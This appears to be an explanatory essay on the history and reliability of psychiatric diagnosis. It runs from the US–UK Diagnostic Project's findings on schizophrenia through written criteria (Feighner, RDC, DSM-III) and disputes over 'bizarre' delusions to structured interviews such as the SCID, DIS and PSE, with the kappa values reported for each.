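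A real difference of that size would have been an important clue to the causes of both illnesses. But doctors had seen a false clue of this kind before. American doctors reported a great deal of chronic emphysema, and British doctors a great deal of chronic bronchitis. Little recounts that international co-operation eventually revealed they were describing the same condition under different names.

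The US–UK Diagnostic Project, a team of psychiatrists and statisticians in New York and London, investigated whether the two countries had different patients or diagnosed similar patients differently. It began with consecutive admissions to one American state hospital and one English mental hospital. Project psychiatrists diagnosed the patients independently of the hospital staff. Cooper and colleagues reported in 1969 that the two hospitals' patients looked more alike in the project's diagnoses than in the hospitals' own. They also concluded that some of the difference was real, because the hospitals admitted somewhat different patients.

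One pair of hospitals could have been unusual, so the team then sampled patients aged 20 to 59 from public mental hospitals across both cities. *Psychiatric diagnosis in New York and London* (Cooper et al., 1972) reports the results for 192 patients in New York and 174 in London.

| Diagnosis | Made by | New York | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Hospital staff | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Schizophrenia | Project | 29.2% | 35.1% |
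| Depressive psychosis | Hospital staff | 4.7% | 24.1% |
| Depressive psychosis | Project | 19.8% | 22.4% |
| Mania | Hospital staff | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Mania | Project | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia nearly twice as often in the New York patients. When the project's psychiatrists used one method in both cities, their rate was six percentage points lower in New York, a gap that could easily be chance in samples of this size. New York's hospital staff diagnosed schizophrenia in 118 of the 192 patients and the project in 56, so the project disagreed with at least 62 of the hospitals' schizophrenia diagnoses. The New York hospitals diagnosed mania in only one patient, while the project diagnosed it in 11.

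The London hospitals' figures in the table are close to the project's, as would be expected when the project used a British method. Its interview schedule, the Present State Examination, came from a research unit at the Maudsley Hospital in London. If the project had used New York's habits as its common standard, the gap between the cities might have closed just as well, with about 60% of patients in each diagnosed as schizophrenic. So although the study shows that most of the national difference came from the people making the diagnoses, it can't show whether London's or New York's concept of schizophrenia was better.

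Nor could the hospital study show why the staff differed. The project's psychiatrists had replaced the hospitals' interviews along with their rules, so part of the gap might have been information variance. Perhaps doctors in New York seldom asked about periods of elation, for example, and therefore seldom found mania. (The project's psychiatrists also knew which city they were in, and could have guessed what the team expected to find.)

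*Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders* (Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues, 1970) found that, leaving aside alcoholics, drug addicts and patients with organic disorders, New York staff tended to diagnose all kinds of patients as schizophrenic. London staff diagnosed some kinds mainly as schizophrenic and others mainly as having an affective disorder. Gurland and colleagues (1969) had found a narrower split in an earlier comparison of two hospitals. Patients with similar symptoms tended to get similar diagnoses in both places, except for a group with marked mood disturbance and little disorganisation, whom New York staff tended to call schizophrenic and London staff affectively ill.

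One would expect that exception if the two staffs had different rules for a patient with both a disturbed mood and a few strange ideas. The mood was enough to decide the diagnosis for London psychiatrists but not for those in New York.

### The same patients on videotape

To rule out differences in interviewing, the project showed the same recorded interviews with eight patients to several hundred American and British psychiatrists (Kendell, Cooper and colleagues, 1971, *Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*). The Americans were mostly from the eastern states.

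Because every viewer heard the same answers, the tapes removed information variance, including any caused by New York doctors not asking about elation. But viewers can't follow up an ambiguous answer, as Boberg and colleagues point out about video studies in general. They probably rely more on their habits than they would with a patient in the room, so the tapes may exaggerate differences that a few more questions would have resolved.

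American and British psychiatrists largely agreed about the most typical patients and disagreed most sharply about two others. One was a young man from Brooklyn with a hysterical paralysis of one arm (paralysis with no physical cause) and mood changes connected with heavy drinking. Schizophrenia was the diagnosis of 69% of the Americans and 2% of the British, who mostly diagnosed a neurosis or a personality disorder instead. For the other patient, 85% of the Americans and 7% of the British diagnosed schizophrenia.

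It is far more plausible that the American and British psychiatrists had learned different concepts of schizophrenia than that carelessness produced the split. If they had all shared one concept and some in both countries had been tired or inattentive, their errors would have lowered agreement within each country, but the proportion diagnosing schizophrenia would have been about the same in both. Carelessness could produce 69% and 2% only if nearly all the careless psychiatrists were in one country and made the same mistake. Kendell and colleagues concluded that the American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness and substantial parts of mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

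The figures for the man from Brooklyn also show how much American psychiatrists disagreed with each other. Two American psychiatrists chosen at random would have disagreed about whether he had schizophrenia 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31), compared with 4% for two British psychiatrists and 68% for one of each. So many of the Americans used a broader rule than the British did, but a sizeable minority did not.

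### Where the two concepts came from

Taylor (1979), in *Schizophrenia*, traces the difference to two founders of the diagnosis. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin used a relatively narrow set of observed features, and British psychiatrists mostly followed him. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who coined the word "schizophrenia", based the diagnosis on two essential elements, flatness of feeling and a loosening of the associations between thoughts. Taylor warns that Bleuler's approach can make the category as vague as "fever" was in the eighteenth century. The category might grow because almost anyone who is frightened, exhausted or deeply depressed may seem flat and lose track of a conversation.

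The official manuals did little to define either concept. According to *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*, the DSM's second edition and the international classification of the same period left room for each psychiatrist to follow inherited, unstated practices. Psychiatrists in two countries could therefore use nearly the same list of names but mean different things by them.

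Psychoanalysis is the other common explanation. *The International Context* (2021), a history that compares British psychiatry with American, describes how thoroughly psychoanalysis dominated American training, while British academic psychiatrists accepted it slowly and critically. Psychiatrists who look for hidden conflicts may well attend less closely to the surface features that separate one disorder from another. But the ward study found that the more analytic psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia *less* often, so psychoanalysis can't have widened the diagnosis simply by making each analyst readier to use it. Perhaps its influence led training programs to neglect diagnosis, and hospital doctors who were not analysts then applied a loose concept of schizophrenia freely, but the evidence doesn't settle this.

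The diagnostic habits of New York psychiatrists were not necessarily those of American psychiatrists in general. In *Psychiatric diagnosis* (1968), Sandifer, Hordern and colleagues showed filmed interviews to psychiatrists in North Carolina, London and Glasgow, and the North Carolina psychiatrists made more neurotic diagnoses than the other two groups. Travellers' impressions of national habits were not much of a guide either. In 1955 the psychiatrist Henri Ellenberger had remarked that it was the English who called almost any emotional trouble a neurosis.

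### Whether the psychiatrists saw the same symptoms

Psychiatrists who watch the same videotape get the same information, but they may not notice the same things. Those trained in New York might have had the same rule for schizophrenia as their British colleagues and seen more signs of it. Suppose the rule requires three signs out of six. If an American sees four in a patient and a Briton sees two, they will disagree about the diagnosis although both have applied the rule correctly. The same tendency across hundreds of psychiatrists would produce the kind of consistent national difference that Kendell and colleagues found.

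There is good evidence that perceptions did differ. *Similarities and Differences in Patient Evaluation by U.S. and U.K. Psychiatrists* (Sandifer et al., 1969) compared how 33 American and eight British psychiatrists evaluated 23 American patients. The Americans reported almost twice as many symptoms. The British reported more symptoms of excess, such as elation, and much less underactivity, such as dependence and indecisiveness. Eight psychiatrists are a small sample, and a psychiatrist who records fewer symptoms has not necessarily seen fewer. Still, a psychiatrist who readily sees elation will diagnose mania more often, so the difference in reported symptoms is consistent with the difference in diagnoses.

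Little goes further and treats perception as the main explanation. He relies on a 1968 study by Hordern and colleagues, in which American and British psychiatrists ranked the signs and symptoms needed for a diagnosis of schizophrenia in a similar order. He reasons that if the psychiatrists agreed on the concept but disagreed on patients, they must have been picking out different things in the patients they observed.

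This doesn't quite follow, because a ranking of signs leaves out how many are enough for a diagnosis. Two psychiatrists may both rank disordered thinking first and flat emotion second, yet one insists on disordered thinking and the other accepts flat emotion alone. A ranking also leaves out how to diagnose a patient who is severely depressed as well, which is where the New York and London hospitals differed. Hordern's finding shows that psychiatrists in the two countries had at least partly similar pictures of a typical case. They could still have drawn the boundary in different places, and their agreement on the most typical tapes alongside extreme disagreement on others suggests that they did.

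In a single case, though, a disagreement over diagnosis can come entirely from how clinicians perceive the patient. Little repeats a story from the psychiatrist Heinz Lehmann about a Latin American trainee who diagnosed schizophrenia from bizarre behaviour and four signs on Bleuler's list: withdrawal, blunted feeling, loosened associations and ambivalence. Lehmann interviewed the patient himself and saw the withdrawal as tension and reserve, the blunted feeling as ordinary Anglo-Saxon self-control, and the ambivalence as reasonable uncertainty about whether to stay in hospital. The only evidence of loosened associations was one imprecisely explained proverb. A stricter list would not have helped much, because the trainee believed he had seen everything on it.

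The diagnosis a psychiatrist expects may affect what he sees. Temerlin (1968) told 25 psychiatrists that two eminent colleagues thought a man looked neurotic but was really psychotic, then played them a recorded interview with the man, who was mentally healthy. Fifteen diagnosed a psychosis, ten diagnosed a neurosis or character disorder, and none found him healthy. In a control group that heard no such suggestion, nobody diagnosed psychosis. Most of Temerlin's subjects mixed inferences with their observations or reported only inferences, and some labelled their inferences as observations.

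A broad concept of schizophrenia could work in a similar way. A psychiatrist who expects most seriously ill patients to be schizophrenic will look for withdrawal, find it, and record both the symptom and the diagnosis. Counting symptoms afterwards would make this look like observation variance, although the concept led the psychiatrist to see the symptom. Gurland, summing up the project's interviews, videotapes and searches of case records, attributed the national difference in admission rates to differing criteria. That is probably right about the main cause, especially given how indiscriminately New York's staff used the diagnosis. But the tapes alone can't establish how much of the difference came from the criteria and how much from what psychiatrists had learned to see.

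To separate differences in diagnostic rules from differences in observation, researchers would need each psychiatrist's symptom ratings as well as the diagnosis. They could infer the rule American psychiatrists used to turn symptoms into diagnoses, then apply it to the symptoms the British had recorded. If this produced most of the Americans' extra schizophrenia diagnoses, the rule would be responsible. If it produced few of them, the Americans must have seen different symptoms in the same filmed patient.

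## How written diagnostic criteria work

New York psychiatrists had never written down their rule for diagnosing schizophrenia, so researchers would have had to infer it from their diagnoses. Around 1970 a group at Washington University in St Louis began to write diagnostic rules down. They published criteria for a small set of disorders in 1972, other researchers extended them, and in 1980 DSM-III gave every American psychiatrist rules of the same form.

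### From St Louis to DSM-III

In the mid-1950s, psychoanalysts, who distrusted diagnostic labels, headed nearly every university psychiatry department in the United States. The St Louis department was an exception. Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and George Winokur wanted to study there how disorders develop over time and whether they run in families, so they needed to define groups of patients in a way that other researchers could reproduce. When one team finds that a drug helps "schizophrenics" and another finds that it doesn't, the conflict means little if the second team would have diagnosed the first team's patients as manic.

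In 1967 John Feighner, a trainee in the department, proposed a review of the papers that research diagnoses were based on. He and five colleagues found many of the concepts in those papers incomplete or vague, and over about nine months of meetings they turned the review into a set of new criteria, which researchers call the Feighner criteria. They cover 14 disorders, though Spitzer (1989) counts 15 in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*.

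The list for depression shows how such criteria come about. Feighner started from a 1957 paper by Cassidy and colleagues, which required a change of mood and any six of ten other symptoms. Cassidy later explained the threshold of six by saying, "It sounded about right." Feighner's group dropped constipation, because most constipated people are not depressed. They added guilt, combined poor appetite and weight loss into one item, and counted sleeping too much as well as too little. A definite diagnosis then required five of eight symptoms. As far as anyone has established, nobody had tested whether five worked better than four or six.

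The group also left out signs they thought psychiatrists could not judge consistently. For alcoholism, they dropped how much and how often the patient drank, because the answers were hard to confirm and a review of 96 earlier cases had produced the same diagnoses without that information. For schizophrenia, they left out flatness of feeling, one of Bleuler's two essentials, which Robins considered mostly the examiner's impression. That decision seems to have been based on his clinical opinion.

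The National Institute of Mental Health was starting a study of depression at several sites, which all had to select the same kinds of patients. For this study, Spitzer and Endicott worked with Robins to revise the Feighner criteria and add missing disorders. The result was the Research Diagnostic Criteria (RDC), which have 25 categories according to Sholomskas (1990), in *Interviewing Methods*.

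Clinicians outside research still had only the second edition of the DSM. Spitzer, who led the work on the third edition, used the two research systems as precedents to persuade his task force to include explicit criteria throughout the manual. One member objected that such criteria were only for research.

The objection had some force, because DSM-III covers more than 200 disorders. The St Louis group had limited themselves to disorders that they believed research had validated, and they recorded everyone else as "undiagnosed". This was as many as a third of their cases, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016). Clinicians have to treat the patients that a study can leave out, and they usually want a name for what those patients have, so DSM-III needed criteria for many conditions that researchers had studied much less.

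### The parts of a criteria set

DSM-II (1968), the second edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes schizophrenia as a group of disorders with characteristic disturbances of thinking, mood and behaviour. The patient may misinterpret reality, sometimes with delusions and hallucinations, show constricted or inappropriate emotion, and be withdrawn or behave bizarrely. The manual adds that in the acute form, "in many cases the patient recovers within weeks". A psychiatrist can learn from this description what such patients tend to be like, but not which features a patient must have to receive the diagnosis.

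*More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976) includes the RDC for the same disorder, shortened below.

**A.** At least two of these symptoms for a "definite" diagnosis, or one for a "probable" diagnosis:

1. The patient believes that others can hear his thoughts, or that someone is putting thoughts into his mind or taking them out.
2. Delusions of being controlled, other bizarre delusions, or multiple delusions.
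3. Delusions other than of persecution or jealousy, for at least a week.
4. Delusions of any type along with hallucinations of any type, for at least a week.
5. A voice that keeps up a commentary on the patient, or voices that talk to each other.
6. "Nonaffective" voices that speak to the patient.
7. Hallucinations throughout the day for several days, or on and off for at least a month.
8. Definite instances of formal thought disorder (speech whose connections a listener cannot follow).

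**B.** The illness has lasted at least two weeks.

**C.** During the active illness, the patient never had a full manic or depressive syndrome that was a prominent part of the illness.

Psychiatrists who agree on the facts about the depressed woman whose diagnosis DSM-I left open have very little room to disagree under the RDC. She avoids her friends and believes that her neighbours are poisoning her. This belief doesn't count towards item 3, because it is a delusion of persecution. It counts towards item 2 only if it is bizarre, and poisoning by a neighbour does occasionally happen. She has no hallucinations, and withdrawal from friends is not on the list. Even if she had one of the eight symptoms, criterion C would rule out schizophrenia, provided that her depression met the separate criteria for a depressive syndrome.

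The durations keep out short-lived states, such as voices that a man hears for two days after going without sleep. They also build in an opinion about what the disorder is. Robins thought of schizophrenia as a deteriorating illness, so the Feighner criteria require six months of symptoms without a return to the patient's earlier level. A man who has been hearing voices for three months can therefore have schizophrenia under the RDC and not under the Feighner criteria, and both verdicts are correct applications of the rules. (Psychiatrists have written several other rival definitions of schizophrenia as well.)

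Criterion C determines which diagnosis to give when a patient seems to qualify for two. The psychiatrists in Ward's study had complained of having to choose one main category without guidance, which a rule like this provides. Revising such a rule can also change a patient's diagnoses even if her symptoms stay the same. Sholomskas gives the example of panic disorder, which DSM-III excludes if the patient has agoraphobia, a fear of places that would be hard to escape from. The 1987 revision, DSM-III-R, allows both diagnoses together. A woman with panic attacks who was afraid to leave her house would have received one of these diagnoses in 1986 and could have received both in 1988. The revision removed DSM-III's hierarchy of exclusions in general, and Surís and colleagues report that later surveys found far more people with several disorders at once.

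Finally, the RDC depend on definitions printed elsewhere. Four of the eight symptoms have a note referring the reader to the manual for a term's definition, and criterion C refers to the criteria for two other disorders.

### Any two of eight

Guze argued that psychiatric disorders rarely have a single feature that every patient shares and nobody else has. Patients with the same disorder resemble each other as family members do, each having most of the typical features but not always the same ones. A category like this suits a list of criteria that patients can meet by having enough of the features, whichever ones they are. Taxonomists call such a list polythetic.

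Requiring every symptom would exclude most patients. If each of the eight symptoms of depression occurred in 80% of depressed people, independently of the others, only 17% would have all eight, while 94% would have at least five.

A drawback of requiring only some of the listed symptoms is that patients with the same diagnosis can differ a great deal. If a diagnosis requires at least *k* of *n* listed symptoms, two patients must share at least 2*k* − *n* of them. For depression under the Feighner criteria, the minimum is 2 × 5 − 8 = 2, and 93 different combinations of symptoms qualify. For definite schizophrenia under the RDC, the formula gives a negative number, so two patients need not share any. One patient might believe that strangers hear her thoughts (item 1) and speak so disjointedly that nobody can follow her (item 8). Another might hear two voices discussing him (item 5) all day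 for a week (item 7).

His only symptom, the two voices, satisfies two items on this list, which makes the diagnosis definite. The criteria as Spitzer prints them contain no rule against counting one symptom twice.

Counting symptoms also affects which patients psychiatrists disagree about. If a depressed man has seven of the eight symptoms, one psychiatrist can miss two of them and still reach the same diagnosis as a colleague who noticed all seven. If he has exactly five, missing one changes the diagnosis. Explicit criteria therefore keep small errors from causing disagreement about patients well above or below the threshold, but a single question or misheard answer can change the diagnosis of a patient near it. The RDC reduce this problem slightly with the "probable" category, but that creates a second threshold between probable and definite.

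### Rules applied to a false story

In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported in *Science* that eight healthy people had gained admission to 12 psychiatric hospitals by complaining of a voice that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". The hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia in every case but one. The study became famous as proof that psychiatrists cannot tell the sane from the insane, but critics attacked its methods from the start, as Ruscio (2015) recounts in *Rosenhan Pseudopatient Study*. Later writers have doubted that Rosenhan reported it truthfully.

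Spitzer, the fiercest of the early critics, applied the RDC to these pseudopatients in a footnote. They reported no delusions, so items 1 to 4 fail. The voice neither commented on them nor talked to another voice, so item 5 fails, and they spoke normally, so item 8 fails. Item 6 applies because a voice was speaking to them. Item 7 depends on how often they heard the voice, and when psychiatrists asked, they said they didn't know. They claimed to have heard it for three weeks, which satisfies criterion B, and they described no serious disturbance of mood, which satisfies criterion C. With one symptom from the list, the diagnosis is "probable" schizophrenia.

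If they had answered "all day, for the past week", item 7 would also have applied and the diagnosis would have become definite. Under the Feighner criteria, the same story would not have counted as schizophrenia, because three weeks is short of the required six months.

Both verdicts follow from the rules, but neither set of rules gives psychiatrists a way to discover that there was no voice. Two psychiatrists who heard the same story and applied the same criteria would agree and both be wrong. Spitzer did not regard this as a weakness peculiar to psychiatry. He borrowed an example from the psychiatrist Seymour Kety, who imagined drinking a quart of blood and then vomiting it in an emergency room. The doctors would diagnose a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that medicine cannot recognise ulcers. That is a fair defence of the doctors, but criteria still cannot make up for bad information.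 Real patients also conceal symptoms, forget them or misunderstand the question.

Even this simple case involves judgment. Item 6 requires the voices to be "nonaffective", meaning roughly that what they say does not express depression or elation. A depressed person might well use the words "empty" and "hollow". Spitzer evidently thought they qualified as nonaffective, but a psychiatrist who heard despair in them would have judged item 6 unmet, leaving the patient with no symptoms on the list and no diagnosis of schizophrenia.

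### The early results

In the same article, Spitzer reported a kappa of 0.88 for schizophrenia for judges who used an earlier version of the RDC on 68 inpatients at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. The kappa in the older studies was 0.57. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 0.57 meant about 18 disagreements, and 0.88 would mean about 5.

The improvement is large, but the criteria may not account for all of it. The judges worked at the institute where Spitzer was developing the RDC, so they may have picked up each other's diagnostic habits. Spitzer doesn't explain how the judges saw the patients, and a shared interview would have removed information variance. He also reports no comparison group of judges who used DSM-II on the same patients. Finally, the sample was small. If a third of the 68 patients had schizophrenia, the 95% confidence interval for kappa would run from about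 0.76 to 1.

Rosenhan had proposed that new diagnostic systems reach a reliability of 0.90 in a variety of settings before being officially adopted, so 0.88 in one institute would not have satisfied him. Spitzer called any such threshold arbitrary. He argued that a psychologist can postpone a decision when a test is unreliable, but a psychiatrist with a suicidal patient has to act, and postponing is itself a decision.

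A later, fuller report, *Research diagnostic criteria* (Spitzer, Endicott and Robins, 1978), found high reliability for diagnoses made with the RDC. Sholomskas cites its kappa values of 0.83 for mania and 0.76 for major depression, for patients whom researchers reassessed after one and a half to two years. These were lifetime diagnoses, which record whether the patient has ever had the disorder. A patient who had recovered by the second assessment could therefore still count as an agreement, but one who had forgotten an old episode could not.

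In 1977, the St Louis psychiatrist John Helzer and his colleagues published a demanding test of criteria of the Feighner type, in which different psychiatrists interviewed the same inpatients separately. For most disorders, they agreed better than psychiatrists had in older studies. But they also used a structured interview, so the patients heard much the same questions twice. The result is good evidence for criteria and structured interviews together, but it can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

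### Words that still need judgment

Written criteria remove criterion variance only to the extent that psychiatrists interpret their wording the same way. In the RDC for schizophrenia, criterion C excludes patients whose mood syndrome was a "prominent" part of the illness. Psychiatrists in New York and London had disagreed most about patients with both a disturbed mood and a few strange ideas, and the word "prominent" can decide the diagnosis for exactly those patients. A psychiatrist with New York's diagnostic habits could judge the mood syndrome present but not prominent, and still diagnose schizophrenia.

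Later editions of the DSM contain many such words. For schizophrenia, DSM-IV (1994) requires work, relationships or self-care to have been "markedly" below the patient's earlier level for a "significant" portion of the time. An accountant who now does simple filing has clearly declined, but it is harder to judge one who has kept the job and stopped seeing friends. DSM-IV also added a requirement of "clinically significant distress or impairment" to criteria throughout the manual. The phrase is nearly circular, because the clinician decides whether distress is clinically significant.

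Researchers have studied "bizarre" more closely than any of these. In DSM-IV, one bizarre delusion is enough to meet the symptom requirement for schizophrenia, while most other symptoms count only if the patient has at least two. Goldman, Hien and colleagues note in *Bizarre delusions and DSM-III-R schizophrenia* (1992) that this extra weight came largely from tradition rather than evidence.

The DSM's definition of a bizarre delusion has changed with almost every edition. In DSM-III it is patently absurd, with "no possible basis in fact". In DSM-III-R it involves something "the person's culture would regard as totally implausible", and in DSM-IV it is clearly implausible, not understandable and not derived from ordinary experience. Suppose a woman believes that the secret service has hidden a transmitter in her tooth. Under DSM-III, whether her delusion is bizarre depends on what engineers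 can build; under DSM-III-R, on what her neighbours would think; and under DSM-IV, on whether a psychiatrist can imagine how she came to believe it.

In *The reliability of "bizarre" delusions*, Flaum, Arndt and Andreasen (1991) asked 45 psychiatrists, ranging from trainees to experts, which of 40 delusional ideas were bizarre. Kappa was below 0.40 for both trainees and experts, and it stayed below 0.40 with a structured definition.

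*The reliability of three definitions of bizarre delusions* (Spitzer, First and colleagues, 1993) reported better results. Twelve raters judged 180 delusions from real patients under the DSM-III-R definition and two alternatives. Kappa was 0.64 for the DSM-III-R definition, 0.65 for one alternative and 0.45 for the other, so neither alternative noticeably improved agreement.

Mojtabai and Nicholson (1995), in *Interrater reliability of ratings of delusions and bizarre delusions*, suspected that agreement was higher in Spitzer's study because the raters were his co-authors and their associates. They sent 30 case descriptions adapted from his study to 50 randomly chosen psychiatrists. Kappa fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. The 30 cases may have been harder than the full set, which would lower kappa by itself. But both studies used the same DSM-III-R definition, so much of the earlier agreement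 probably came from what the raters had in common besides the text.

Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006), in *Diagnosing delusions*, found that across the literature, the highest kappas for bizarre delusions came from studies whose raters had trained together or conferred. Without those studies, the average kappa was 0.39. Psychiatrists agreed much more about delusions in general, with an average of 0.69. Bell and colleagues concluded that psychiatry should reject the concept of a bizarre delusion until someone finds a reliable way to diagnose it.

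Cermolacce, Sass and Parnas (2010) disagree. In *What is Bizarre in Bizarre Delusions?*, they argue that bizarreness lies partly in how the patient experiences the belief, and that researchers who define it by content alone leave out what an experienced clinician responds to in the room. If they are right, judges who read only a one-sentence description of a delusion lack the evidence they need. That may explain some of the low figures, but Bell and colleagues also list low kappas from structured interviews, including 0.27 to 0.30 in a 1983 study by Kendler and colleagues. If bizarreness does depend partly on the patient's experience, it is also harder to define in written rules, because a psychiatrist's sense of strangeness in a conversation is the sort of impression that Robins wanted to keep out.

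### Where the definitions stop

Defining a vague word introduces other words that may also be vague. Cermolacce and colleagues point out that the words in the definitions of "bizarre" are themselves poorly defined or not defined at all. To judge whether something is "totally implausible" to the person's culture, a clinician must decide which culture counts. A woman who hears her dead grandmother's advice may seem ordinary to her congregation and very strange to the rest of her town. A definition of "culture" would contain further words that somebody could question, as would every definition after it.

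"Delusion" has the same problem. DSM-IV defines it as a false belief that the patient holds firmly despite proof to the contrary. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* opens with the philosopher Tim Thornton's remark that "Whatever is made explicit, something is always left implicit." It gives the example of someone who is sure that the authorities are watching him, finds proof of it in every trivial event, and turns out by coincidence to be right. Most psychiatrists would still want to call him deluded, even though his belief isn't false. The definition could make an exception for him, but the exception would need its own definition of "coincidence" or "proof".

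Psychiatrists can stop defining terms once they reach words they already apply in the same way. "At least two weeks" needs no further definition, although two psychiatrists may still get different dates from the patient. This is why the St Louis group chose durations, counts and events, such as running away from home, over qualities such as a lack of guilt. Their choice has a drawback if the quality they left out is more central to the disorder than the event they included.

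When a vague word has to stay in the criteria, raters can learn to apply it more consistently by discussing cases together. Keller's *Test-retest reliability of assessing psychiatrically ill patients in a multi-center design* describes meetings in which raters who had used the RDC discussed each disagreement and classified the reason for it. The meetings showed which criteria needed clearer wording, and where the wording was adequate but the raters needed more training. Goldman's raters, who reached a kappa of 0.78 on bizarre delusions, had discussed their symptom ratings every week for a year and a half before the study. They must have relied partly on past cases and discussions to decide what counted as "bizarre", and a psychiatrist elsewhere could not get these from the manual.

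A committee can also delete a word from the criteria. DSM-5 (2013) dropped the special rule for bizarre delusions. Cermolacce and colleagues cite estimates that only 4% to 8% of patients with schizophrenia had qualified through a bizarre delusion, so few diagnoses depended on the rule. "Clinically significant" would be much harder to remove. Without that phrase or a similar requirement, a man who dislikes spiders and checks his boots for them every morning could come close to meeting the criteria for a phobia.

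## What structured interviews add to written criteria

A psychiatrist can apply written criteria only to symptoms they know about. Suppose a depressed woman comes to a clinic. Eight years ago, for ten days, she hardly slept, felt wonderful and bought two cars she couldn't afford. Under DSM-IV, those ten days probably make her illness bipolar disorder, but she remembers them as a happy time and doesn't mention them. A psychiatrist who never asks about past mania will diagnose major depression and a colleague who asks will diagnose bipolar disorder, even though both applied the same criteria correctly to what they heard.

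*Differences Between Clinical and Research Practices in Diagnosing Borderline Personality Disorder* (Zimmerman and Mattia, 1999) measured how much an interviewer's questions affect the diagnosis of this disorder, a lasting pattern of unstable moods, relationships and self-image. At an outpatient practice in Rhode Island, clinicians interviewed 500 new patients in their usual way and diagnosed the disorder in two (0.4%). Trained raters at the same practice then asked 409 later patients a set list of questions about the disorder and diagnosed it in 59 (14.4%).

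Everyone used DSM-IV, so the wording of the criteria can't explain the difference. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, but the groups had similar backgrounds and reported similar symptoms. Some clinicians may have suspected the disorder and not recorded it, because at a first visit they focus on the illness that needs immediate treatment. Still, a 36-fold difference is hard to explain unless most clinicians never asked the relevant questions.

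### One symptom through the SCID

Spitzer and Janet Williams wrote the first version of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) to go with DSM-III. It is semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has set questions but may add others. According to Columbia Psychiatry, it is meant for clinicians or trained mental health professionals who know the DSM criteria.

The DSM-IV version requires the interviewer to ask the woman whether she has ever felt so good or so excited that other people thought she was not her normal self. She says there was a good patch once. The interviewer asks what it was like and how long it lasted, and can rephrase the question if her answer is vague. The booklet prints the criterion beside the question, an abnormally elevated or irritable mood for at least a week. The interviewer scores 1 if the symptom is absent, 2 if it is present but falls short of the criterion,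 and 3 if it meets the criterion. The score is the interviewer's judgment, so her "yes" would not get a 3 if she had only enjoyed a holiday.

If she doesn't meet the criterion, the interviewer skips the other questions about mania. Otherwise, the interviewer asks about seven more symptoms, including a reduced need for sleep and reckless spending. If she has had three of these, with serious consequences, and neither drugs nor a physical illness caused the episode, it counts as manic. The interviewer then follows the booklet to a diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

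The set questions reduce information variance, because every interviewer has to ask about mania. Printing the criterion beside the question also helps with observer error when a psychiatrist knows a rule but forgets part of it. The interviewer still has to decide how hard to press and whether the answers meet the criterion. Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt (1994), in *Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R*, give the example of a patient who describes poor concentration. One rater counts the symptom as present, while another judges the same answer to be just below the threshold.

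The skip rule saves time, but it makes a few early answers very important. If the woman says "not really" and the interviewer accepts that, nobody will hear about the cars.

### A script for lay interviewers and a glossary for psychiatrists

Surveys of mental illness in the general population need thousands of interviews, and psychiatrists are too expensive to do them all. The St Louis sociologist Lee Robins (1981) described the Diagnostic Interview Schedule (DIS), which people with no clinical background can give. The interviewer reads each question as written and records the answer in fixed categories, and a computer applies the criteria. The same answers can yield diagnoses under DSM-III, the Feighner criteria and the RDC.

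The script reduces differences between interviewers more than the SCID does, and the computer applies every rule each time. But the patient now does much of the interpreting. The woman has to decide for herself whether the question covers her ten good days. Michael First, who helped write later versions of the SCID, points out in *New study casts doubt on reliability of mental health diagnosis interviews* (2026) that the interviewer in a fully scripted interview may not mention that two answers contradict each other.

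Robins had psychiatrists and lay interviewers independently question the same 216 people using the DIS, to test whether lay interviewers could get the same results from the script as psychiatrists. Erdman, Klein and colleagues (1987), in *A comparison of the Diagnostic Interview Schedule and clinical diagnosis*, instead had lay interviewers give the DIS to 220 psychiatric patients and compared the results with the diagnoses in the patients' charts. Across 13 diagnostic categories, kappa averaged 0.14 and never exceeded 0.39. Agreement was worst for phobias, where patients overemphasised their fears. Scripted interviews can be expected to produce this error, because the interviewer can't ask whether a fear of dogs has ever stopped the patient from doing anything unless the script includes that question.

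Charts leave things out, so errors in the DIS don't explain all of the disagreement. If 1,000 patients had both a usual interview and a structured one, with the rates of borderline personality disorder that Zimmerman and Mattia found, the charts would list the disorder for 4 patients and the structured interview would find it in 144. Even if those 144 included all 4 from the charts, kappa would be only 0.05. An average kappa of 0.14 therefore shows that the DIS and the charts are not interchangeable, but not which was more often wrong. Erdman and colleagues concluded that a clinician should evaluate what the DIS collects, especially when diagnosing an individual.

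The Present State Examination (PSE), which the US–UK project used, relies on trained judgment instead. The psychiatrist is given suggested questions but keeps asking until satisfied that a symptom, as defined in a glossary, is present or absent. According to Aboraya and colleagues, the glossary of the PSE's successor, the Schedules for Clinical Assessment in Neuropsychiatry, defines the symptom for each question in detail and gives reasons for excluding similar ones. Psychiatrists who dislike a definition can still apply it during the interview.

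A glossary mainly reduces observation variance, because it gives two psychiatrists who hear "I felt wonderful" a common standard for telling elation from ordinary happiness. They still have to decide when they have asked enough and how well the patient's words match the definition. In the PSE, psychiatrists also rate symptoms separately from making the diagnosis, so researchers studying disagreement can see whether two psychiatrists differed over a symptom or over the diagnosis that followed from it.

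### Recorded interviews and separate interviews

Segal and colleagues' review describes the largest early test of the SCID, published by Williams and colleagues in 1992. Twenty-five mental health professionals at six American sites and one German site interviewed 390 patients and 202 nonpatients. Two randomly matched interviewers saw each person separately within two weeks. For current disorders, the overall kappa was 0.61 among patients and 0.37 among nonpatients. Most disorders were rare among nonpatients (4% had major depression), which lowers kappa even if the interviewers are just as accurate.

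The review also covers a Norwegian study by Skre and colleagues, in which other raters scored audiotapes of 54 SCID interviews. The study's kappas were mostly much higher.

| Diagnosis | Same interview on tape (Skre) | Separate interviews, patients (Williams) |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Major depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.95 | 0.56 |
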